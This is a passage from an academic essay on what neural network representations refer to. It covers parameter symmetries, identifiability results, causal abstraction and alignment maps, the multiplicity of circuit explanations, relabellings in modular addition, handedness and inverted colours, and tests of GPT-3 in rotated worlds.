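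In the lorry network, the input (5, 2) gives the hidden units the values (3, −3), and ReLU turns these into (3, 0). If we rotate (3, −3) by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, we get about (4.2, 0). ReLU leaves this vector unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −3), so the output is 0 instead of 3. Rotating the values before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can therefore change the output. We can still reorder and rescale the units, but we can't choose new axes freely.

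Without an activation function between two matrices, no axes are special, because any invertible matrix inserted after the first can be cancelled by its inverse before the second. So a single coordinate of a query usually has no significance of its own, whereas it makes sense to ask what a single ReLU unit responds to. Zhao and colleagues also describe radial activation functions, which rescale a vector by a factor that depends only on its length. These allow any rotation or reflection but not every invertible matrix.

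Whether a change of basis matters also depends on what researchers measure. Unlike a rotation, an arbitrary invertible matrix can change which vectors are nearest neighbours, but a linear probe can compensate for either. If the table of activations changes from *A* to *AM*, changing the probe's weights from *W* to *M*⁻¹*W* keeps its predictions the same. Gurnee and Tegmark's penalty on large weights would alter the result slightly unless *M* is a rotation or reflection, which leaves the size of the weights unchanged.

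### When equal outputs require matching representations

So far we have asked how much a representation can change while the outputs stay the same. Identifiability results set limits on this freedom. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved an early result of this kind for models that assign probabilities by the formula

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

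where *f*(*x*) is the last vector the model computes from a text *x*, *g*(*y*) is a learned vector for the token *y*, and the sum covers every possible token *y*′. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT are among the models that fit this description.

Suppose a second model, with vectors *f*₂ and *g*₂, gives the same probabilities as the first. If we divide the probability of one token *y* by that of another token *z*, the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms then gives

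(*g*₂(*y*) − *g*₂(*z*)) · *f*₂(*x*) = (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*z*)) · *f*(*x*).

If the vectors have *m* dimensions, we choose *m* pairs of tokens and put the differences between their vectors in the columns of matrices *L*₂ and *L*. The *m* equations together say that *L*₂ᵀ*f*₂(*x*) = *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*), and if both matrices are invertible,

*f*₂(*x*) = (*L*₂ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*).

The matrix on the right is the same for every text, so a single linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's.

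The requirement that *L* and *L*₂ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It needs at least *m* + 1 tokens, whose vectors must differ in enough independent directions. GPT-2 has enough tokens, since it has about 50,000 and far fewer dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to models that do not meet the condition. It considers linear properties such as the parallel offsets from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either every model with the same output probabilities has such a property or none does.

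But separately trained models almost never have exactly the same probabilities. Training usually reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a model's probabilities are from those in the data. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their representations close together. In their construction, both models are almost certain of the same token for each input, but they arrange the tokens differently in space. The resulting disagreements are about tokens with almost no probability, so they add very little to the KL divergence.

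A stricter comparison gives a better guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared logits, which are the values *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) before the model converts them into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their last-layer representations must be nearly linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence also implies close logits if no token's probability falls below some τ, but the bound on the squared distance between logits is the KL divergence multiplied by

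4(log τ)²/τ.

With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is more than 23 million. The bound therefore says little about real language models.

These theorems cover only the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers. If training always leads to the same outputs, and later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, then a layer's representations agree between training runs up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to

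√(2*L* + *L*²).

For *L* = 0.01 this is about 0.14, and for *L* = 3 it is about 3.9. The scaled lorry network shows why the condition matters. Its outgoing weight of 1/4 shrinks distances along one axis to a quarter, which requires *L* to be at least 3, so under the theorem its geometry can differ a great deal from the original's. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although some common training methods push networks towards meeting it.

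### Why alignment does not determine targets

Suppose researchers find that unit 7 in one network plays the same role as unit 212 in another, and they reorder the second network's units to match the first. As with the English and Danish word vectors, they have learned which vehicles correspond but not what those vehicles represent. If a symmetry turns each vector *v* into *Tv*, we can assign *Tv* the same target as *v*, whether that is a place or a number. Fixing a basis has the same limitation because it only determines which coordinates we use to describe the vehicles. The networks trained on the two valleys' logs need no alignment, but they represent different valleys.

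Nelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call a representation statistically identifiable if separate training runs produce the same one, up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it matches hidden variables in the process that generated the data. Structural identifiability requires assumptions about that process as well as about the model. Even then, it doesn't settle what the representation is about, because the mathematics describes only the form of the process. Towns and the numbers paired with them satisfy the same equations. When we say that the hidden variables are the positions of towns, we rely on knowing where the data came from.

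In *What do Language Models Model?*, a draft he archived with some reservations, Klein (2025) applies the idea of invariance to the format of representations rather than their targets. If every position in a transformer can attend to every other, reordering the input vectors reorders the output vectors in the same way. Real models add information about position to the vectors, so they can still distinguish "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats". Klein uses such invariants to work out what format a transformer uses, such as a set or a list. He stresses that a format in this sense doesn't determine content, since the same kind of list can hold subway stations, words or groceries.

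### Relations that depend on the description

Parameter symmetries do affect the search for targets in one way. A relation among vehicles is a poor candidate for carrying content if it changes when we redescribe the network without changing its function. In the lorry network, scaling one unit changed which input was nearest to (3, 2), but later processing compensated exactly, so the nearest-neighbour relation cannot explain why the network gives the right distances.

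Scaling leaves other relations unchanged. If we multiply each unit's activation by its outgoing weight, the original and scaled networks give the same values: (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In an attention head, we can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and adjust the keys to compensate. This preserves the score between each query and key, but it may change the distance between two queries. For example, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 3 and 2 with the key (3, 2). If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, the scores are still 3 and 2, but the distance between the queries rises from about 1.4 to about 10.

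This is also a problem for Søgaard's first reply to Newman, that cosine distance fixes how similar two vectors are. The linear maps in Roeder and colleagues' theorem can change the angles between last-layer vectors without changing any output probability. These maps preserve parallel offsets and the predictions of linear probes, so those are better candidates for a reply to Newman.

A structuralist can object that scaling a unit does more than redescribe the network. Reordering the units only relabels them, but scaling changes the numbers the network stores and could affect how it responds to noise or further training. If a theory of content takes those effects into account, the distances that scaling changes may matter to it.

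Training may also favour some weights over others. Theiss and colleagues consider the versions of a one-layer network with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the lorry network, scaling a unit by *c* makes its share of this sum 2*c*² + 1/*c*², which is smallest when *c* is about 0.84. Both units get the same scale, so (2, 3) is again the nearest neighbour of (3, 2), and every wider version with the smallest weights has the same distances. More generally, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights gives a single geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the network's function. If training reaches such weights, distances between vectors reflect how the network uses them, but the same distances fit two thermometers as well as two lorries.

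## Whether a network has one definite structure to match

So far we have mostly taken the network's structure as given. We chose distances, offsets or attention scores among its internal states and asked what else in the world had the same structure. But researchers also have to decide which parts of a network's state count as separate items and which relations among them matter. If they can choose freely, they can find almost any structure they like in a single network with fixed weights.

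### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers often describe a network's computation as an algorithm, meaning a set of variables with rules for calculating some from others. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is correct. The algorithm has to predict both the network's outputs and what happens when someone interferes with the calculation partway through.

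One test case is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. For circle, circle, star, moon, the answer is "no". An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. *L* is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, *R* does the same for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" when *L* = *R*.

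To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on an input whose first pair doesn't match, and save the part of the activations they think encodes *L*. They then run the network on circle, circle, star, moon and paste in the saved part. *L* and *R* should now both be 0, so if the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer expected from the algorithm.

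In a trained network, there may be no group of units that encodes *L* and nothing else. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a one-to-one function that translates a layer's activation vector *h* into new coordinates. Suppose φ(*h*) = (*u*, *w*), where *u* contains the coordinates assigned to *L*, and suppose the other input gives (*u*′, *w*′). The network then continues its calculation from

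φ⁻¹(*u*′, *w*).

A method called distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize interchange accuracy. In its first experiments, φ could only rotate or reflect the activation space, and that was enough to find *L* and *R* in a network trained on the task.

More flexible maps can find variables that a network does not seem to calculate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with two intermediate units. Unit 1 calculates *L*, unit 2 calculates the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies unit 2. Neither unit calculates *R*. But the two units have the same value exactly when *R* is 1, so φ can translate their values into *L* and *R*.

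For the input circle, circle, star, moon, unit 1 is 1 and unit 2 is 0, which φ translates into *L* = 1 and *R* = 0. If we change *L* to 0 and translate back, unit 1 becomes 0 and unit 2 becomes 1, so the circuit's output is "yes", the same as the algorithm's. The circuit passes every other interchange test too.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a network and an algorithm give the same outputs, and some further assumptions hold, there is an alignment map under which the network passes every interchange test for that algorithm. This result applies to almost any network. The tests can use only values that arise from real inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind.

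The main idea is easiest to see in a single layer. We number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ map the activation vector for input *i* to a vector whose coordinates all equal *i*. Any one coordinate identifies the input, so a lookup table can convert it into the value of any variable in the algorithm. We can then let the first coordinate stand for *L* and the second for *R*.

If we take *L* from input 8 and everything else from input 3, we get the coordinates

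(8, 3, 3, …, 3).

No input produces this vector, so we can still choose the activation vector that φ⁻¹ maps it to. The lookup table gives the value of *L* for input 8 and of *R* for input 3, and from these we work out the algorithm's answer. If it is "yes", we choose an activation vector that the later layers turn into "yes". We do the same for every other mixture. The proof then repeats the construction layer by layer and extends φ to the rest of the activation space.

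| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3, … | The inputs and their mixtures use up only a countable set of vectors, and the activation space has uncountably many |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations | No layer loses information that a lookup table needs |
| From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output without a tie | We can find a vector that gives the right answer for each mixture |
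| The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer | However many variables we swap, a spare coordinate still identifies the rest of the calculation |
| The network solves the task | The network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes |

The condition about ties matters because when an output wins outright, small changes to the activation vector don't change it. Uncountably many vectors therefore lead to each output, so every mixture can have its own vector.

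Input-injectivity, the assumption that different inputs give different activations, excludes some networks. The lorry network from the previous section violates it, because positions 5 and 2 produce the same hidden vector as positions 6 and 3. No alignment map could recover either lorry's position from that vector. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested.

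### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used the network's own units as coordinates, the second could only rotate or reflect the activation space, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space in complicated ways.

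They first tested a small network that had learned the task about pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for *L* and *R* fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer uses these variables by then. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. When they applied their most complex maps to a network with random weights, accuracy was still above 80%.

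One candidate algorithm was harder to fit. It copied the first item and calculated the answer from the copy and the other three items. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, which is about as good as guessing on a yes-or-no task. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the reversible network was too small to use it.

In the second task, indirect object identification, a language model given "Ana and Ben met at the station, and Ben handed the ticket to" should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With nonlinear maps, accuracy reached 100% on models of every size when their weights were random.

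These models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption. They probably reach high interchange accuracy because the map has learned to do the task itself. The map can compute the order of the names from the activations, then produce an activation vector that the random later layers turn into the right name. High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network itself uses the variable.

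Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map built from an eight-layer reversible network reached almost perfect accuracy before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. The variable was therefore easier to find in the trained network, which a researcher who looked only at the most powerful map's best score would have missed.

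Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network doesn't use. Researchers had already faced the same problem with powerful probes.

### Many explanations of one small network

A network may also lack a unique structure for reasons other than nonlinear maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking for each input whether it alone is true.

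They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange test. They found such groups for both algorithms, 159 in total. These counts leave out explanations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, so they don't include the ambiguity between "and" and "or" described earlier.

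The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this variety may be real, because a network can contain several mechanisms for the same task, in which case more than one circuit is correct. But a circuit that can perform the task by itself need not be what the whole network relies on, and two algorithms that assign different roles to the same units cannot both be complete explanations of the network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a circuit with one extra unit is not obviously wrong.

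Nobody can list all the circuits in larger models, so researchers have to search for one with approximate methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who used the same software on the same model would report the same mechanism. He varied seven choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, using only settings from published implementations. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again indirect object identification. He used fixed rules to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

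Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of the resulting statements differed 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common to its late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers they pointed to, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the search produces more agreement than chance.

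This preprint covers one model and one task, and it shows only that the methods are unstable. The model may still have a definite mechanism. If some of the published settings are bad, better methods might agree with each other. The results from the small XOR networks are harder to dismiss this way, because many explanations of those networks met the same standard perfectly.

### Rocks, walls and generalisation

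Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that philosophers met this problem earlier, when they argued about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a naive account almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, while a rock in the sun warms from 10 degrees to 11 and then 12. If we count 10 and 12 degrees as A and 11 degrees as B, the rock has run the program on that account.

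The usual reply to triviality arguments is that a real computer would also have behaved correctly if the program had started in another state. Chalmers added that the parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object, with matching causal relations among them. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it meets these requirements. Interchange interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances, and the network passes those tests.

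Geiger and colleagues accept the surprising conclusion that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They see some value in this, since anyone with the alignment map could control the network as if it ran the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour we have already observed. A good one should also help us predict what a network will do with new inputs or after more training.

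Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and with faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she follows the algorithm with *L* and *R*, we should expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, because she only has to judge whether the arrows match and then continue as before. The corresponding test for a network is whether the same alignment map still picks out the right variable for a new kind of input.

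The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments did badly on such a test: they worked on new sentences containing names from the training data, but failed on sentences with different names. A map that had captured the model's own way of tracking the order of names should have worked for those too. Geiger and colleagues also cite a positive result from 2025, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as a price given in an unfamiliar currency.

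The appeal to generalisation also helps us identify mistakes. Suppose a network follows the algorithm with *L* and *R* except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same, and so gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits the network better, and under that algorithm nothing inside the network went wrong. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction.

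### Generalisation compared with linear maps

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones would also block the theorem, since a linear map cannot assign an arbitrary number to every input. One reason for this restriction is that most operations in a network begin by multiplying activations by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. A linear change of basis can also often be cancelled exactly, as we saw in the previous section. In the Pythia experiment, accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues were tempted to take this as support for linear encoding, but could not find a formal argument for it.

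However, not every network represents variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use a vector's direction to record a symbol and its length to record the symbol's position, and no rotation separates the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no established case of a nonlinear variable like this in a large pretrained language model. Allowing only linear maps can also be too weak a restriction. Linear maps sometimes reached higher accuracy on the task than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations even without using rotations.

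Generalisation is a better criterion than linearity because it can test any map. A map, linear or not, deserves to be taken seriously if and only if it works on names, currencies or tasks it was never trained on. Linearity is still a sensible first guess about which maps will generalise.

Even so, testing on more inputs does not always distinguish between algorithms. In the two-unit circuit, the map that treats the circuit as comparing *L* with *R* works for every possible input, so no new input could count against it, but more training might. Suppose we retrain only unit 1 so that it can also compare arrows. If the circuit worked by comparing *L* with *R*, its final answers should improve too. They won't, because unit 2 does not use unit 1's result. This kind of test is stricter than interchange accuracy, and researchers would have to decide which kinds of retraining count.

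### Arbitrary relations inside the network

As in Newman's objection, freedom to choose relations makes a match trivial. Newman was concerned with relations in the unobserved world, whereas here the arbitrary relations are inside the network, and the two problems can occur together. In the example of the irregular figure, only one pairing of four vectors with four cities preserved the distances. But if we may first apply any one-to-one map to the vectors, we can move them wherever we like before measuring, so any pairing will fit even though we have kept ordinary distance among the cities. Structuralists who answer Newman by insisting on natural relations in the world therefore need a similar restriction on relations among activations.

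The internal problem is easier to investigate because researchers can record and change every activation in a network, retrain the network and observe the effects, whereas Newman's opponent knew only the structure of the unobserved relations. The theorem also leaves more to discover than Newman's argument did, because a network must solve the task and preserve enough information about its inputs, while Newman needed only the right number of things.

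Solving the internal problem would not determine what a network represents. Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have content, and ask only how the states in between get theirs. The permutation argument still applies to the inputs and outputs, and we cannot answer it with interchange tests.

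## Symmetric targets and their mirror images

Even if we rule out contrived relations in the world and inside the network, more than one pairing can fit, because the target may have symmetries. If any pairing fits perfectly, the number that do equals the number of automorphisms of the target, as we saw with the rectangle of four cities. Some familiar targets have many automorphisms, or even infinitely many.

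### Relabelling the numbers

In addition modulo 7, we add two whole numbers from 0 to 6 and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2. Suppose we multiply every number by 3 and again keep the remainder.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Every sum is still correct. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6.

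This works for any prime *p* and any multiplier *u* from 1 to *p* − 1. The new labels add up correctly because *u*(*a* + *b*) = *ua* + *ub*. They are also all different, because if *ua* and *ub* left the same remainder, *p* would divide *u*(*a* − *b*), which is impossible unless *a* = *b*.

No other relabelling preserves addition. A relabelling that preserves addition must send 0 to itself, since 0 is the only number that changes nothing when added. If it sends 1 to *u*, it must send 2 to 2*u*, because 2 = 1 + 1, and 3 to 3*u*, and so on. So exactly *p* − 1 relabellings preserve addition, one for each nonzero *u*, counting the one that changes nothing.

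Addition modulo 113 therefore has 112. It is also the task in a well-known early study of how a small network computes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They found that it places each number *a* on several circles, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is the frequency of the circle. Their main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* to get the position of *a* + *b* on each circle, and its score for a possible answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum of

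cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

over the five frequencies. One circle would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five circles weighted equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

These frequencies depend on which vector we pair with which number. If we relabel each number *a* as 14*a*, the circle with frequency 14 becomes a circle with frequency 1, on which the labels run in their usual order. The other four frequencies become 54, 11, 3 and 36. (This treats *k* and 113 − *k* as the same frequency, since they differ only in which way the numbers run round the circle.)

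Networks that start from different random weights settle on different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in one type of two-layer network, frequencies compete within each hidden unit during training and the starting weights determine which one dominates. This fits the symmetry of the task, since the complete table of sums is the same under all 112 labellings and so favours no frequency over another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses such relabellings to give every hidden unit a frequency of 1. Units then look alike even when they come from networks that earlier researchers thought used different algorithms.

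The input determines which vector represents which number. Each number has its own input unit, so the vector for 5 is the one the network computes when unit 5 is on. Knowing which number goes with one unit, other than the unit for 0, is enough to determine the rest. But the sums alone don't establish such a match. Unit 5 stands for 5 because the researchers use it that way, and if they had connected each number *a* to unit 14*a* from the beginning, the table of sums over the units would have been identical.

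A second relation can also remove the ambiguity. The experiments in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) include multiplication modulo 113, which by itself allows 48 relabellings. Relabellings that preserve addition multiply every number by some fixed *u*, and *u*(*ab*) = (*ua*)(*ub*) for all *a* and *b* only if *u* is 1, so only the relabelling that changes nothing preserves both addition and multiplication. If a network used the same vectors for both tasks, its structure would determine which vector goes with which number.

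### Maps, hands and radio messages

Suppose we want to draw a map of some towns on a flat plain from a list of all the distances between them. We can put the first town anywhere. The second can go in any direction from the first, at the listed distance. The third must lie on a circle around each of the first two, and these circles usually cross at two points, one on each side of the line through the first two towns. Once we choose a side, the distances fix the position of every other town.

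Our three choices correspond to shifting, rotating and reflecting the finished map. If *R* is a rotation or reflection and *t* is a shift, moving every point *x* to *Rx* + *t* preserves distances because

‖(*Rx* + *t*) − (*Ry* + *t*)‖² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*R*ᵀ*R*(*x* − *y*) = ‖*x* − *y*‖².

If the towns form an irregular pattern, we can still use distances to match each vector to its town. But the distances don't determine which direction in activation space is north, or whether a step in some other direction goes east or west.

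Immanuel Kant discussed the choice between mirror images in 1768. A left hand and a right hand can have the same distances between all their corresponding points, yet a left glove does not fit a right hand. Philosophers call such pairs incongruent counterparts. Huggett (2024) explains in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There* that someone who had only a list of the distances could build either hand, since both would match the list.

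Kant concluded that space must exist independently of the things in it, since the relations among a hand's parts do not make it a left hand. Huggett argues that this does not follow, at least if space obeys Euclid's geometry. In a world that contains only hands of the same size and shape, each hand could be moved to coincide exactly with some of the others but not with the rest, so the hands fall into two classes. Being a left hand means belonging to one of these classes, and we choose by convention which class to call "left".

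Handedness also depends on the number of dimensions. We cannot turn a cardboard letter F into its mirror image by sliding it around on a table, but we can by picking it up and turning it over. Activation spaces often have thousands of dimensions, so we can turn over a two-dimensional map in them in the same way. Considered by itself, such a map is therefore neither the right way round nor reversed.

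The science writer Martin Gardner asked how we could explain "left" by radio to beings on a distant planet if we and they could observe no asymmetrical object in common. He called this the Ozma problem, and Van Cleve and Frederick include his essay on it in *The Philosophy of Right and Left*. Telling these beings that the human heart is slightly to the left would help only if they had already seen a human being.

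The distant listeners could identify their right hands by repeating an experiment from 1956. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and found that more electrons came out in one direction than in the other. If you curl the fingers of your right hand in the direction the nuclei spin, your thumb points away from where most of the electrons go. With your left hand, it points towards them. If the listeners' planet were made of antimatter, the result would be reversed and they would pick the wrong hand.

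A model that learns only from text is in a similar position to Gardner's listeners, because text relates "left" to other words, such as "clockwise" and "east". In a mirror-image copy of our world, people would write almost the same sentences, apart from reports of experiments like Wu's, but they would use "left" for what we call the right. If a model's vector for "left" represents our left rather than theirs, it does so because of where its training text came from.

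### Inverted colours

In the seventeenth century, John Locke considered the possibility that a violet looks to one person the way a marigold looks to another. If one person's colour experiences were a perfect rearrangement of another's, the two would agree about which colours are alike and would use colour words in the same way, so nothing they said or did would reveal the difference. This inverted-spectrum argument works only if the relations among colours have a nontrivial automorphism.

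In 1999, the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined which rearrangements of the colours could go undetected. He found that reversing the rainbow would be detectable, but that three other rearrangements might not be, depending on how much certain colour categories matter. He also proposed the isomorphism constraint, a general limit by which behaviour can reveal the relations among a person's colour experiences but nothing else about those experiences.

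Colour space has several asymmetries that may rule out an inversion. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. On a standard screen, pure yellow has a CIELAB lightness of about 97 out of 100, and pure blue about 32. We therefore cannot swap yellow and blue without changing lightness, because no blue is both as light and as vivid as that yellow. Swapping red and green is harder to exclude, but philosophers who doubt that inversion is possible say that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. English also has a basic word for light red, "pink", but none for light green.

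If no rearrangement preserves all these relations, a sufficiently detailed match between vectors and colours would determine which vector goes with which colour, though a coarse match like BERT's might not. The asymmetries also do not rule out Palmer's more general possibility that someone could have experiences of an entirely different kind that stand in all the same relations, including the asymmetrical ones.

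### A language model in rotated worlds

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used symmetry to test language models trained only on text. They tested colours as well as the grid directions described earlier. Each colour example was an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue, followed by the colour's name.

A model might succeed just by memorising similar grids or colour tables from its training data. Patel and Pavlick therefore also used altered worlds. In some, they rotated the compass or the colour codes, or exchanged opposites such as left and right, which preserves the relations among the words. In others, they assigned the words to positions at random. In the hardest tests, the model had to produce words that the examples had left out. For instance, it might be given examples of north, east and northeast, and then have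 to name south, west and southwest.

| GPT-3's accuracy on omitted words | Original world | Rotated or exchanged | Scrambled | Random guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (left, top and so on) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | less than 1% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the original one, but much worse in the scrambled ones, so it was probably relying on relations among the words rather than on memory. The four smaller GPT-2 models did no better than chance on directions.

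GPT-3 scored low even though the marking was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Patel and Pavlick write that accuracy on colours was over 40%, but their table gives 23%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies of colour and direction as evidence that the structure of language models' representations mirrors the structure of what they represent. The results from the rotated worlds support this, but they also show that the structure alone did not determine which side "left" referred to. If GPT-3's training had firmly linked "left" to the left side of a grid, exchanging left and right should have made the task harder, but it did not. Either the link was not firm, or a few contrary examples were enough to override it.

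### How many anchors a symmetry needs

An anchor is a vehicle whose target we know independently of the structural match, for instance from its causal history. A set of anchors determines the whole pairing if every automorphism except the identity moves the target of at least one anchor.

| Target and relation | Number of automorphisms | Anchors that settle the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners of a rectangle, distance | 4 | Any one corner |
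| Numbers under addition modulo 113 | 112 | Any one number except 0 |
| Eight corners of the cube of RGB codes, distance | 48 | Pure red, green and blue |
| All points of a plane, distance | Infinitely many | Three points not on a line |
| All points of three-dimensional space, distance | Infinitely many | Four points not in a plane |
| A hundred people, same or different person | 100! | Any 99 people |

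When the number of automorphisms is finite, each useful anchor removes at least half of those that remain. Suppose one of them, *s*, moves the anchor's target. Following each automorphism that leaves the anchor's target in place with *s* gives an equal number that move it. A target with *N* automorphisms therefore never needs more than log₂ *N* well-chosen anchors. For addition modulo 113, the limit is six, although one is enough.

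Settling handedness also takes little information. Huggett notes that any handed object in three-dimensional space has four points on its surface that we cannot line up with the corresponding points on its mirror image. On a flat map, knowing whether three towns run clockwise or anticlockwise is enough to settle it.

Real networks are likely to need more anchors because their structure matches a target only approximately. In the colour test, GPT-3 was given 63 examples and still named fewer than a quarter of the omitted colours correctly. A mistaken anchor can also make the whole pairing wrong. If we pair one corner of the rectangle with the wrong city and then match the distances, we will pair the other three corners wrongly too.

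A few anchors can determine so much only because we have fixed the relation in advance. If we allow pushed-forward relations, each anchor determines only its own target, as in the last row of the table.

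## Whether isomorphic alternatives are genuine rivals

Anchors are worth finding only if the pairings they exclude are wrong. Two interpretations can look different without disagreeing about anything. In a glass of ice water, a Celsius thermometer reads 0 degrees and a Fahrenheit thermometer reads 32, and both are right. Some philosophers think that isomorphic interpretations of a language differ only in this way, and the same could be true of a network.

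### Manuals and scales

One linguist could translate Quine's "gavagai" as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit part", if each adjusts the rest of their translation manual to fit. Quine held that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to beyond the choice of manual, which, as Nimtz (2005) stresses, is different from saying that the fact is hidden from us. Quine later admitted that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name for his thesis than "inscrutability".

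The thesis also applies to people who share a language. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, explains that on Quine's view two English speakers translate each other's "rabbit" as "rabbit" because this is the simplest of the schemes that fit the evidence equally well.

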